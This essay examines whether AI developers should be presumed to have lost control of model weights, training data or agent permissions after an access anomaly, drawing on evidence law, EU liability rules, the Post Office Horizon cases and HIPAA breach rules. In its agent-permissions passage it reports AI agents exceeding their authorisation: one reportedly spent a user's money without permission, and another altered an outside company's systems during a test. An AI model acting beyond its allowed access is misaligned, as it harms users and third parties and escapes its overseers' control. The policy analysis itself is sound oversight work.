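# Rebuttable presumptions of compromise for AI model weights, training data and agent permissions

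## What it means to presume that an AI developer has lost control

A rebuttable presumption is a rule that treats one fact as true once someone has shown another, unless contrary evidence appears. In many legal systems, for example, a court will presume that a person is dead if nobody has heard from them for seven years, but a relative can rebut this by producing a recent letter. US health-privacy rules use a similar presumption for patient records.

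A presumption of compromise would apply a rebuttable presumption to AI developers, the companies that train large models. An asset is compromised when the developer loses exclusive control of it because someone copied, altered or used it without permission. The asset might be the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), the training data, or the permissions that let an AI agent act on other computer systems. Once someone found signs of an intruder, the rule would treat control as lost until the developer showed otherwise. Without such a rule, an outsider who suspects a theft generally has to prove it, mostly from records that the developer holds.

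### An unknown account and a gap in the logs

In a hypothetical case, the security team at an AI developer notices that an account nobody recognises has spent 48 hours on a server that can read the weights of the company's best model. The login records are complete, but the network logs, which would show egress (data leaving the protected network), are missing 17 of the 48 hours because a disk filled up. The team closes the account and rotates credentials, cancelling the old passwords and keys and issuing new ones. It finds no sign of a copy of the weights outside the company.

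Nobody can tell from the gap in the records whether someone took the model. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, put the storage size of frontier models in the terabytes. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send over a link that carries one gigabit a second, so the gap is long enough for several copies. A harmless disk fault would leave the same gap. A contractor's forgotten test account and a careful foreign intelligence service could also produce identical records.

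Suppose a regulator hears of the login. Because the records that could show whether someone copied the weights do not exist, the regulator will probably fail if it must prove that someone did, and the developer may fail if it must prove that nobody did. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on which of them has the burden of proof.

### The five parts of the rule

A presumption rule has five parts: a trigger, a presumed fact, a burden, rebuttal evidence and a consequence. A drafter can get any one of them wrong even if the other four are right.

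The trigger, which lawyers call the "basic fact", is the fact that activates the presumption. Here it is the unexplained login, which is an access anomaly, or a sign that a person or program may have reached a system or asset without permission. Someone still has to establish the trigger, and only the developer saw the login. The presumption would therefore be of little use unless the developer had to report access anomalies or someone else had the right to inspect.

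The presumed fact is what the decision-maker then treats as true, in this case that someone copied the weights. Drafters need to state it exactly, because "the developer lost control" could mean that a stranger was able to read the file, now has it, or changed it. The developer would need different evidence to rebut each of these claims.

The burden of proof determines who must rebut the presumption and how strong the rebuttal must be. Rebuttal evidence is anything that can help meet that burden. For example, the developer might trace the account to a contractor, or show that hardware capped the server's outgoing link at ten megabits a second, so less than a tenth of a one-terabyte file could have left during the missing 17 hours. A bare statement that the team looked and found nothing should count for little, because the team had no records of those hours to examine.

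The consequence is what happens if the presumption is not rebutted. It could be a confidential report to a government agency, a working assumption that a hostile state can now run the model, or a fine. The same 48 hours might well justify the report but not the fine.

### Producing evidence and persuading with it

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

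The difference would decide the 48-hour case. Say the developer hands over the 31 hours of network logs that it has, along with an engineer's statement about the full disk, and the regulator ends up thinking that theft is exactly as likely as not. If the presumption shifted only the burden of production, the developer has done enough. It produced some evidence, the presumption drops away, and the case for theft fails because nobody has shown it to be likelier than not. If the presumption shifted the burden of persuasion, the developer loses on identical evidence. Had it handed over nothing at all, it would lose under either version. (US federal courts shift only the burden of production in most civil cases, unless a statute provides otherwise.)

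The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill that the advocacy group drafted for US states to adopt, would place the heavier burden on AI developers, though on a different issue. A developer who blames a harm on someone else's changes to its model would have to prove, as more likely than not, both that the changes happened and that they caused the harm.

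### Access, acquisition, alteration and use

An intruder can access, acquire, alter or use an asset, and proof of one is not proof of the next. Access means being able to reach the asset, acquisition means taking a copy, alteration means changing the asset, and use means running the model, training on the data or acting with the permissions. The unknown account certainly had access, so the only dispute is whether it also acquired, altered or used the asset. Only those three acts count as compromise as defined above.

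Security researchers make similar distinctions. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) map threats to model development and deployment, and separate unauthorised access to developers' machines from theft of training datasets, copying of trained weights and tampering with the software pipeline.

Legislators have chosen different steps. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of the most capable models, counts "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" weights as a critical safety incident, even if no harm results. The House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) also covers access and theft, and adds attempted theft that had "a credible prospect" of success. By contrast, a sense-of-Congress clause in H.R. 8283, a bill before the U.S. Congress, concerns the "unauthorized acquisition" of model capabilities, including weights.

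Whether a presumption is needed depends on what triggers the duty to report. If access triggers it, the developer must report the 48-hour login once it has good reason to think the account unauthorised, without presuming anything. If the trigger is acquisition, the login is not enough evidence, and the duty would apply only if acquisition were presumed.

### Three assets, lost in different ways

If the server also stored part of the training data and a token that let one of the company's AI agents change other systems, the same 48 hours would raise a different concern for each asset.

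| | Model weights | Training data | Agent permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The account could open the weight file | The account could open the dataset | The account could see the token |
| Acquisition | An outsider has a copy of the model | An outsider has a copy of the records | An outsider holds a working token |
| Alteration | Someone changed how the model behaves | Someone planted or edited records | Someone widened what the agent may do |
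| Use | An outsider runs the model | An outsider trains on the data or publishes it | Someone acts on other systems through the agent |

Stolen weights are the starkest case of lost control. Ordinary customers of a closed model submit inputs and receive outputs without getting the weights, as the NTIA, a US government agency, explains. A thief who has the weights doesn't need the developer's servers, and so escapes the monitoring and account bans that run there. RAND found that the thief would need only two other things, the model's architecture, which might be inferred from the weights, and computing power to run the model. In 2024, RAND priced that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the risks from stolen weights to those from openly released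 models, "but potentially without any of the mitigations".

Copying a model's weights also leaves the original in place, so a model that still works may nonetheless have been copied. The developer also can't recall a copy. RAND counted at least one leading model that had "irreversibly leaked", citing reports about models from Meta and Mistral, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly documented instance of confirmed theft as of December 2025. That record doesn't support the idea that most intrusions end in a stolen model. It is not very reassuring either, since a careful thief leaves nothing missing and has no reason to announce the theft. Because nobody knows how often such thefts happen, a presumption for weights has to rest on who holds the evidence and on how much harm a missed theft would do.

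The rule is easier to apply to weights because a company can keep them as discrete files on secured servers and, at least in principle, record every attempt to read them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with research know-how, which spreads through conversations, documents and people's memories.

Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND pointed out, so they never had exclusive control of that data to lose. But a thief who copies private records, such as customers' conversations, permanently ends the developer's exclusive control of them. Alteration may be worse than copying. If the unknown account had write access to the dataset, its user could have planted records that would shape every model later trained on them. The developer can restore a clean backup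 of the dataset, but that doesn't fix models already trained on the altered data. Alteration is easier to disprove than copying, though, because a developer that recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset before the intrusion can compute it again and see whether anything changed.

Agent permissions are the credentials, tools and rights that let an AI agent act on other systems. The developer can revoke them in minutes, which makes any stolen token useless, but the agent's earlier actions may be harder to reverse. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from a US policy group, cites OpenAI's experimental agent Operator, which reportedly spent a user's money without authorisation. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes a more serious case, in which a testing vendor's misconfiguration let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1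 reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, and the model altered an outside company's internal systems. Revoking the model's access would stop further changes but would not by itself restore those systems.

In both of these cases, the agent itself went beyond what people had allowed and no thief was involved, so a presumption limited to stolen credentials would miss them. For agents, it is probably more useful to presume that the agent did something unauthorised while nobody was recording it than to presume anything about who holds copies of what. US lawmakers have begun to work on liability for such actions. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports on Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which covers developers whose agents cause harm.

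### For and against

The case for the rule is that the developer holds the logs and decided what to log and how long to keep it, so it can find out what happened far more easily than anyone else. The findings in the Future of Life Institute's model bill describe developers as having "functionally exclusive access" to the training data and control mechanisms that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) makes a related argument about reporting duties: a report exists to produce information, so the law should not require that information before anyone files one. And if outsiders must prove theft, bad records, such as those with the 17 missing hours, protect the developer that kept them.

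The objection to this presumption is that the developer may have to prove a negative, since logs cannot establish that no copy of a file exists anywhere. A developer that lost nothing could fail the test because a full disk interrupted its logging, and then face the same consequence as one whose model a foreign government is running. The objection is strongest against a rule that demands certainty. It is much weaker if the developer need only show that copying was unlikely, though with 17 hours unrecorded it might be unable to show even that.

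### The nearest existing proposals

As of December 2026, no law appears to apply a presumption of compromise to model weights or agent permissions, and no proposal to do so has surfaced. Some measures address related problems. Illinois will require large developers to guard weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from January 2027, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. That duty does not settle what a regulator should believe when the protection may have failed. Under the two reporting bills in the U.S. House of Representatives, the reporting period starts when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which leaves the developer to interpret its own missing logs. The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to preserve weights and telemetry after a government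 order, which would save some of the evidence that a rebuttal needs.

In *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, legal scholars Hiller and Sewell propose that courts presume certain AI systems malfunctioned unless the other side rebuts it. Presuming malfunction is different from presuming that a developer has lost control, but their reasoning carries over fairly directly. They object to systems that escape review through "self-designed opacity", and a developer that keeps poor logs also creates opacity that hinders review.

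The closest match is a clause in the Future of Life Institute's model bill. Developers would have to keep records for at least six years, including records of how they secured weights and training data against theft. If a developer could not produce the records for the relevant period, the court could draw an adverse inference, that is, assume the missing records would have counted against the developer. This is weaker than a presumption because the court could choose not to draw the inference. The inference also concerns whether the model was defective, not whether anyone copied it. It arises only in a lawsuit over harm, so it would not be available on the Monday morning after the 48-hour login, when nobody had yet been hurt.

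## How courts shift the burden of proof

No law presumes that a developer's weights have been compromised, but courts have long shifted the burden of proof onto employers, railways, hospitals and manufacturers when they held most of the evidence in a dispute. English criminal law instead put the burden on people who had almost no records, with disastrous results.

### Probability, access to proof and policy

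The committee that drafted the US Federal Rules of Evidence attributed presumptions to "fairness, policy, and probability", in notes reproduced in Justia's *Title 28, Appendix—Rules of Evidence*. Probability is the simplest reason. A properly addressed letter usually arrives, so a court presumes that it did. Fairness often depends on who has access to proof. If a customer leaves a crate with a warehouse in good order and gets it back smashed, many courts presume that the warehouse was careless, because only its staff know what happened. Policy matters where lawmakers would rather err in one direction. North Dakota presumed that a person who died of a gunshot had died by accident, so an insurer that wanted to avoid paying had to prove suicide.

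Nobody knows how often unexplained logins end in theft, so probability gives little support to a presumption that weights were compromised. The presumption still needs some basis in probability, however. In 1910 the US Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi statute that presumed a railway was negligent if its trains caused an injury. The case involved a derailment, and the court required a "rational connection" between the proved fact and the presumed one. In 1929 it struck down a similar Georgia statute in a case about a collision at a level crossing, because a collision alone doesn't suggest that anyone in particular was careless. The drafting committee found the two decisions hard to reconcile, but thought later case law had removed the constitutional doubt in civil cases.

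The contrast still helps in choosing a trigger. A full disk on its own is like the crossing collision, since disks fill up for many innocent reasons. An unknown account that could read the weights for 48 hours is closer to the derailment.

Courts are stricter in criminal cases. In two 1965 cases, the Supreme Court let juries infer from a defendant's unexplained presence at an illegal still that he was helping to run the business, but not that he possessed the still. Inferring copying from access is roughly like inferring possession from presence, so a criminal penalty that presumed copying from a login alone would probably face the same objection.

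### Thayer's presumption and Morgan's

Lawyers disagree about what should happen to a presumption once the opponent produces evidence against it. James Bradley Thayer, a Harvard law professor, wrote in an 1898 treatise that a presumption only forces the opponent to produce evidence, and disappears once the opponent does so. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory. Edmund Morgan, who taught at Harvard a generation later, thought this theory gave presumptions too little force, because any good reasons for a presumption still hold after the opponent produces evidence. On Morgan's view, the presumption shifts the burden of persuasion, so the opponent has to prove that the presumed fact is false.

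Congress chose between these views when it enacted Federal Rule of Evidence 301, which governs presumptions in federal civil cases. The Supreme Court's draft followed Morgan. The House preferred a compromise in which a presumption would survive contrary evidence and itself count as evidence. The Senate's judiciary committee objected that presumptions "are not evidence, but ways of dealing with evidence", and noted that California had repealed a similar rule after 93 troublesome years. Congress adopted the Senate's version, which shifts the burden of production but leaves the burden of persuasion where it was. *§ 5.05 Federal Rule 301*, a textbook chapter on vLex, treats this as essentially Thayer's view.

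Under the "bursting bubble" theory, a party needs little evidence to rebut a presumption. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), a woman had shown enough to raise a presumption that her employer had discriminated against her. The appeals court required the employer to prove that it had acted for lawful reasons. The Supreme Court held that the employer only had to produce admissible evidence of such a reason, which a lawyer's argument could not replace, and did not have to persuade the court that the reason was the true one.

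*St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) took this further. Melvin Hicks was a Black supervisor at a Missouri halfway house, and his employer said it fired him for breaking rules. The trial judge did not believe this explanation, but was not convinced that race was the real reason either. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Hicks was not automatically entitled to win. The employer's evidence had ended the presumption even though the judge disbelieved it. A judge or jury could still infer discrimination from a false explanation, but did not have to.

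Suppose the developer in the 48-hour case calls one engineer as a witness. She testifies that she checked a live traffic display every hour through the 17 hours with no network logs, and saw no large transfer. The display kept no history. The regulator doubts that anyone checks a screen hourly for 17 hours, and notes that a thief could have spread a one-terabyte copy over the whole gap at about 130 megabits a second, which she might have missed at a glance.

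Under Thayer's view, her statement ends the presumption if a reasonable jury could believe it, even if the regulator does not. The regulator may still infer copying from the login, but the evidence as a whole has to persuade it. Under Morgan's view, a doubtful statement helps the developer very little, because the developer has to show that copying probably did not happen.

| What the developer offers | Thayer's view | Morgan's view |
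|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Developer loses | Developer loses |
| The engineer's statement, which the regulator disbelieves | Presumption ends; regulator may infer copying but need not | Developer loses |
| The engineer's statement, after which the regulator cannot tell | Developer wins | Developer loses |
| Convincing proof that the link was too slow to carry a copy | Developer wins | Developer wins |

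Lawyers sometimes play down the difference between the two views because evidence is rarely perfectly balanced. The difference matters much more when records are missing, because a regulator looking at a 17-hour gap may be unable to say whether theft is likely.

A US regulator probably couldn't adopt Morgan's version on its own. In *Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court struck down a Labor Department rule under which benefits claimants won when the evidence was evenly balanced. In formal agency hearings, the burden of persuasion stays with whoever asks for the order unless a statute provides otherwise.

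Legislatures have more freedom. Florida's evidence code has both kinds of presumption, according to the lawyer's website Florida Justice. It uses the weaker kind mainly to help a court decide the case in front of it, and the stronger kind to carry out a public policy. A presumption of compromise serves both purposes. The developer holds the logs, which is a reason to make it produce them. To make the developer lose when nobody can tell what happened, a legislature would also have to argue that missing a real theft is worse than wrongly presuming one.

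### A barrel of flour and an unconscious patient

Negligence law has its own doctrine for accidents that only the defendant can explain, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's window in Liverpool onto a man walking past. He couldn't show what had gone wrong inside, and the trial court threw out his case. The Court of Exchequer reversed. Chief Baron Pollock reasoned that barrels do not roll out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, and that it would be absurd to make the injured man find witnesses from inside the building. The dealer had control of the barrel, so he had to prove any facts that cleared him.

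*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) extended the idea to a group. Joseph Ybarra woke from an appendectomy in a California hospital with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious, he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him, or how. The state's supreme court held that everyone who had been in charge of him could be required to explain his injury. At the retrial, the staff who had treated him testified that they had seen nothing go wrong. The judge held all the defendants liable anyway, and an appeals court agreed. That result was much harsher than the doctrine's usual effect, which vLex describes as allowing an inference of negligence but not requiring one.

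*Ybarra* applies quite well to a modern server. A developer may share control with a cloud provider and several contractors, none of whom wants to explain the missing 17 hours. The cloud provider may have its own network records. A rule requiring everyone with control to explain would bring those records out, but courts would sometimes blame an uninvolved contractor.

The inference itself transfers less well to the 48-hour login. The barrel had clearly hit Byrne, and the dispute was about whether carelessness had caused it, but nobody knows whether the login led to any harm. *Res ipsa* might support a finding that the developer was careless to let an unknown account reach its weights, although a capable state can get past careful defenders too. It doesn't support a finding that the account's user copied the weights, because nobody can say that logins of this kind ordinarily end in theft.

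### Logs that were lost and logs that nobody kept

Courts can also penalise a party that loses evidence, but US federal courts have limited power to do so for electronic records. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies only if a party should have kept the records for current or expected litigation, lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and the information cannot be obtained elsewhere. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The court can presume that the lost records were unfavourable only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them, which requires more than gross carelessness.

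Under Rule 37(e), if a manager at the developer wiped the 31 surviving hours of network logs to keep them out of a lawsuit, a judge could presume that the logs were unfavorable to the developer. If an automatic process deleted them because nobody remembered to switch it off, the judge could order measures to repair the harm but could not presume this. If a 30-day retention limit removed them before anyone suspected an intruder, the rule would normally not apply, because the developer did not yet have a duty to keep them for a court.

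The 17 missing hours are even further outside Rule 37(e), because the disk was full and the server never wrote those logs, so the developer had nothing to preserve. A developer that records very little is therefore safer under the rule than one that records everything and deletes some of it to thwart a lawsuit. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, describe the same weakness in copyright disputes over AI, where penalties for destroying evidence don't cover a design choice that avoids creating it.

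US wage law requires employers to keep records of their workers' hours, and courts can shift the burden of proof to an employer whose records are inadequate. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), workers sought pay for time that their employer had not properly recorded. The Supreme Court held that the workers could prove the amount of unpaid work by reasonable inference. The employer then had to produce precise figures or show that the inference was wrong. It could not object that the estimate was inexact when its own inadequate records were the reason.

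The workers still had to prove that they had done some unpaid work. By analogy, the case offers good support for estimating how much an intruder copied, but weaker support for presuming that the intruder copied anything. It also shows that a legislature can put companies at a legal disadvantage for lacking records, provided that it has already required them to keep those records. The Future of Life Institute's model bill likewise backs a record-keeping duty with an adverse inference.

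### Article 10 and the abandoned AI directive

The European Union has written presumptions for disputes about complex technology. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who sues over an injury still has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but the presumptions in Article 10 make that easier.

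A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, but can show that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it.

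The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions, but Article 10 does not specify how strong the rebuttal must be. The required standard may vary between countries. German civil procedure, for example, ordinarily requires proof that the presumed fact is false, which is close to Morgan's view.

The disclosure trigger is probably the best one to adapt for model weights. A developer that withheld its network logs would face a presumption, and the claimant would not have to show why it withheld them. However, the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a developer that kept no logs would not trigger the presumption. The fallback might cover some of those cases, but only where the claimant can already show that a defect is likely. The directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, but it gives a regulator no way to act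 on a suspected theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It was meant to help injured people who could prove that a company had broken a duty, but not that the breach had made an opaque system behave as it did. Courts would have presumed this causal link if the company had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, the breach had probably influenced the system's output, and the output had caused the damage. If a company defied a court order to disclose or preserve evidence, courts would have presumed that it had breached its duty.

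Under the Commission's proposal, the defendant in a case about a high-risk AI system could have avoided the presumption of causality by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The exception would be worth copying for presumptions of compromise. If such a presumption exists because only the developer can see the records, giving inspectors full access to good records removes much of the reason for it.

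### A presumption of taint

Mukherjee and Chang propose the nearest thing to a presumption about where a model came from. They worry that a developer could train a model on copyrighted books without permission, train a second model on its output, and repeat the process until nobody could trace the books. Once a court has found that the first model's training infringed copyright, the plaintiff would have to make an initial showing that the later model is "principally derived" from the earlier one, for example because its developer started from the earlier model's weights or trained it largely on the earlier model's output. The court would then presume that the later model is tainted.

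The later model's developer could rebut the presumption by proving an independent and lawful training history. The evidence would include licences, cryptographic fingerprints of the datasets and a record of which saved version of the model led to which. Alternatively, the developer could show that it had retrained the model on clean data or made it "unlearn" the infringing material, subject to an independent audit. Tests that try to detect particular works in a model's training data would count only as supporting evidence, because Mukherjee and Chang consider them too error-prone to be decisive.

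This is a much more cautious trigger than an unexplained login. Nobody has to explain anything until a court has found wrongdoing, so the presumption concerns only how far the wrong has spread. A comparable rule for weights might apply to a rival's suspiciously similar model after a confirmed theft, but it would not help decide whether the theft had happened.

Mukherjee and Chang accept that a presumption under Rule 301 shifts only the burden of producing evidence, but they want courts to treat a clean training history as an affirmative defence, which the developer would have to prove. This would shift the burden of persuasion, as Morgan wanted, without calling the rule a presumption. Their best precedent is a patent statute that makes an accused manufacturer prove that it did not use a patented process. But Congress enacted that rule, and it applies only if the patent owner shows a substantial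 likelihood that the manufacturer used the process and has made a reasonable but unsuccessful effort to find out. Courts may be reluctant to go as far without a statute.

### The Post Office's computers

English criminal law presumes that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer was operating properly before a court would admit a document it had produced. Parliament repealed that section on the Law Commission's advice, and the common-law presumption replaced it. The UK government's 2025 call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, describes the result as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

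The Post Office relied on that presumption when it prosecuted subpostmasters, the people who run its local branches. Its Horizon accounting software, supplied by Fujitsu, showed shortfalls in their accounts, and the Post Office treated these as theft. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. The presumption can't explain the whole increase, because Horizon's errors also produced many more apparent shortfalls to prosecute.

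In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system.

The threshold for rebutting this presumption is low in principle, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, and once the defence meets it, the prosecution must prove to the criminal standard that the computer was reliable. But a subpostmaster could see only the shortfall on the screen, while Fujitsu held the records of known errors. Someone who can't get the evidence can't meet even a light burden of production. This is a reason to worry more about who has to rebut a presumption than about how strong it is.

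A presumption of compromise would usually put the burden on the party that has the records. The same problem could still arise if the burden fell on a small developer whose cloud provider kept the network logs and refused to share them. The English presumption could also help a developer unfairly, because in a prosecution the court would start by assuming that the developer's logging system had worked, although an intruder with enough access might have edited the logs.

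Reform has been slow. The government's call for evidence closed in April 2025, and no official response appears to have followed. In the House of Lords, Baroness Chakrabarti and other peers then tried to amend the Victims and Courts Bill. In a February 2026 debate reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, Chakrabarti argued that existing practice had already led to serious wrongful convictions. The amendment she moved in March, set out in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Courts could have admitted other computer evidence only if reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

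Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could make a case without proper access to the system, as Parallel Parliament records. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, cited a letter from the minister about practice in other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany expects systems to meet formal test protocols, yet neither country's criminal courts had stopped functioning. Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister would rather change the rules of criminal procedure than the statute. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

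In May 2026, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rule changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. The minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), also record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. That concern is fair, because many prosecutions now involve computer output that nobody disputes. The presumption that a computer worked appears to remain in force as of December 2026.

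## How data breach law presumes a breach

US health-privacy law puts the burden of rebuttal on the organisation that holds the records, whereas the subpostmasters had to rebut a presumption with records that Fujitsu held. If someone accesses a patient's file without permission, the hospital must presume a breach and tell the patient, unless it can show that a compromise is unlikely. This rule is probably the closest existing precedent for a presumption that model weights have been compromised.

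### From impermissible access to a letter

The rule is part of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) regulations, which bind health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle records for them. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote and enforces the rule. Its text is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2020).

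The presumption applies to any acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health information that HIPAA's privacy rule does not permit. It applies, for example, when a nurse opens a neighbour's file out of curiosity, even if she copies nothing.

Three exceptions keep harmless mistakes from counting as breaches. The first covers an employee who opens the wrong record in good faith. The second covers an accidental disclosure between two people at the same organisation who are both allowed to see patient records. The third applies if the organisation believes in good faith that the recipient could not have kept the information. HHS gave an example in the preamble to the current rule (Federal Register, 2013), in which a nurse hands a patient someone else's discharge papers and takes them back before he can read them. The organisation has to prove that an exception applies.

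Otherwise, the organisation must presume a breach unless it demonstrates a "low probability" that the information has been compromised. It must assess at least four factors:

1. what the information was, how much of it there was, and how easily someone could identify the patients
2. who used or received it
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
4. how far the organisation has reduced the risk since.

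An organisation can skip the assessment and send the notices. It must notify patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. It must notify HHS of a breach affecting 500 or more people at the same time as it notifies patients, and of smaller breaches once a year.

The 60 days start when any employee or agent, other than the person who committed the breach, first knows of the incident or would have known with reasonable diligence. Some commenters asked HHS to start the period only once an organisation had investigated and concluded that a breach had occurred. HHS refused, so an organisation doesn't get extra time because it is unsure what happened. HIPAA's approach would start the period when an engineer first noticed the unknown account, whereas the reasonable-belief test in the two U.S. House bills would let a developer argue for weeks about whether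 17 missing hours were sufficient grounds.

An organisation that decides against notice must keep its written assessment but does not have to send it to anyone. According to HHS in the Federal Register, if HHS challenges the decision at a hearing, the organisation has both "the burden of going forward" (the burden of production) "and the burden of persuasion". HIPAA therefore follows Morgan's view, unlike Rule 301. This rule also has the kind of statutory support that *Greenwich Collieries* calls for, because Congress had already required these organisations to prove that they sent every notice they owed.

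In one respect HIPAA requires more than Morgan's view does. Suppose the developer in the 48-hour case persuades a regulator that the chance of copying was 30%. Under Morgan's view the developer wins, because copying probably did not happen. Under HIPAA's test it would probably have to report, since 30% is hard to call low. HHS put no number on "low", and the regulation doesn't define "compromised", so a drafter who borrowed the wording for weights would need to add a threshold and a definition.

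### The abandoned harm test

HHS's first version of the rule, in 2009, was more lenient. It counted an incident as a breach only if it posed "a significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm" to the patient. HHS wanted the rule to match state breach laws. It also wanted to spare people frequent letters about trivial events, because they might be frightened at first and later start ignoring the letters.

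About 60 of the roughly 70 public comments on this test supported it. Hospitals, insurers and some members of Congress argued that the organisation knew most about the incident and could best judge its likely effects. The ten or so opponents included consumer groups and other members of Congress. Some wanted notice of every impermissible use or disclosure, so that patients could judge the danger for themselves. Others proposed a middle course: the organisation would assess whether the information had been compromised, not whether the patient would be harmed.

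HHS largely adopted the middle course in 2013, although most comments favoured a different approach. It gave three main reasons in the Federal Register. Organisations might have read the harm test as a much higher threshold than HHS intended. Commenters couldn't tell whether notification was the default. And harm to an individual was too subjective a standard, so different organisations would reach different answers on similar facts.

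HHS also rejected several alternatives. A duty to report everything would have required notices even in cases such as a fax sent to the wrong doctor, who calls to say that she has destroyed it. One commenter wanted HHS to presume that there was no breach if an organisation had a notification policy, completed a risk assessment and documented that it had followed the policy. HHS kept the burden of proof on the organisation. Another commenter wanted independent assessors, which HHS thought unnecessary because an organisation that must prove its case already has good reason to investigate properly, though this is true only if someone is likely to check.

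The law firm Verrill wrote that the presumption "effectively turns the prior rule on its head", but HHS described it as a clarification and did not expect it to significantly affect the number of reports.

The reasons for dropping the harm test apply even more strongly to weights. The harm from a stolen model depends on who has it, what they want and what they can do with it years later, and the developer knows none of this. The developer can, however, sometimes tell from its records whether a copy left its systems. Harm still matters when legislators decide which models a rule should cover, but a developer shouldn't have to predict it before deciding whether to report.

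### Ransomware and encrypted records

The presumption did not settle how to treat attacks in which someone takes control of data without any sign of copying it. In a ransomware attack, for example, the attacker encrypts the victim's files and demands payment for the key. *When do covered entities need to report ransomware incidents to HHS* (2016), a DataBreaches.net post, reports that people at a health-privacy conference gave varying answers when asked whether a hospital had to report an attack that only locked its data.

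Under guidance HHS issued in July 2016, a ransomware attack on electronic patient records is "presumptively a HIPAA breach", according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Issues New Guidance on Ransomware* (2016). HHS argues in its *FACT SHEET* that someone who encrypts the files has taken "possession or control" of them and so has acquired them. A hospital can still rebut the presumption. It might identify the exact strain of malware, work out what it does, look for attempts to send data to the attackers' servers, and check whether the malware spread to other machines.

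Those are good templates for rebuttal evidence, because they draw on how an attack works as well as on what the logs recorded. Analysis of a known piece of malware may show that it cannot send files out. Such analysis would be weak evidence about a human intruder with a working login, who can choose any method.

Under HHS's interpretation of "acquired", an attacker who locks a developer out of its own weights has acquired them, even without copying them, because the attacker has taken control of them. That interpretation would not cover an account that could merely read the weights, so drafters who adopted it would need a separate provision for that case, which is the more worrying one for weights.

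HIPAA also exempts data the organisation has encrypted to an approved standard. If a thief steals a properly encrypted laptop that is switched off, the owner does not have to assess the risk or notify anyone. But many disk-encryption systems unlock files automatically while the computer is running, so malware that arrives when an authorised user is logged in can read them too. HHS therefore treats those files as unencrypted and presumes a breach.

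That limit would matter a great deal for weights, because models in use run on machines that can decrypt them. A developer could fairly claim the exemption for an encrypted backup on a stolen drive, but not for the server in the 48-hour case, which could read the weights and presumably let the unknown account read them too. The exemption would therefore cover the copies that are easiest to protect but few of the copies an intruder is most likely to reach.

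### The four factors and the 48-hour login

HHS gave examples of evidence that might lower the probability of compromise. Set against them, the developer's evidence looks thin.

| Factor | What might help a hospital | What the developer has |
|---|---|---|
| The information | Few details that identify patients | The complete weights of its best model |
| The recipient | Another hospital bound by the same privacy rules | An account that nobody recognises |
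| Actual acquisition | Forensic tests showing that nobody opened the files on a recovered laptop | Network logs for 31 of the 48 hours |
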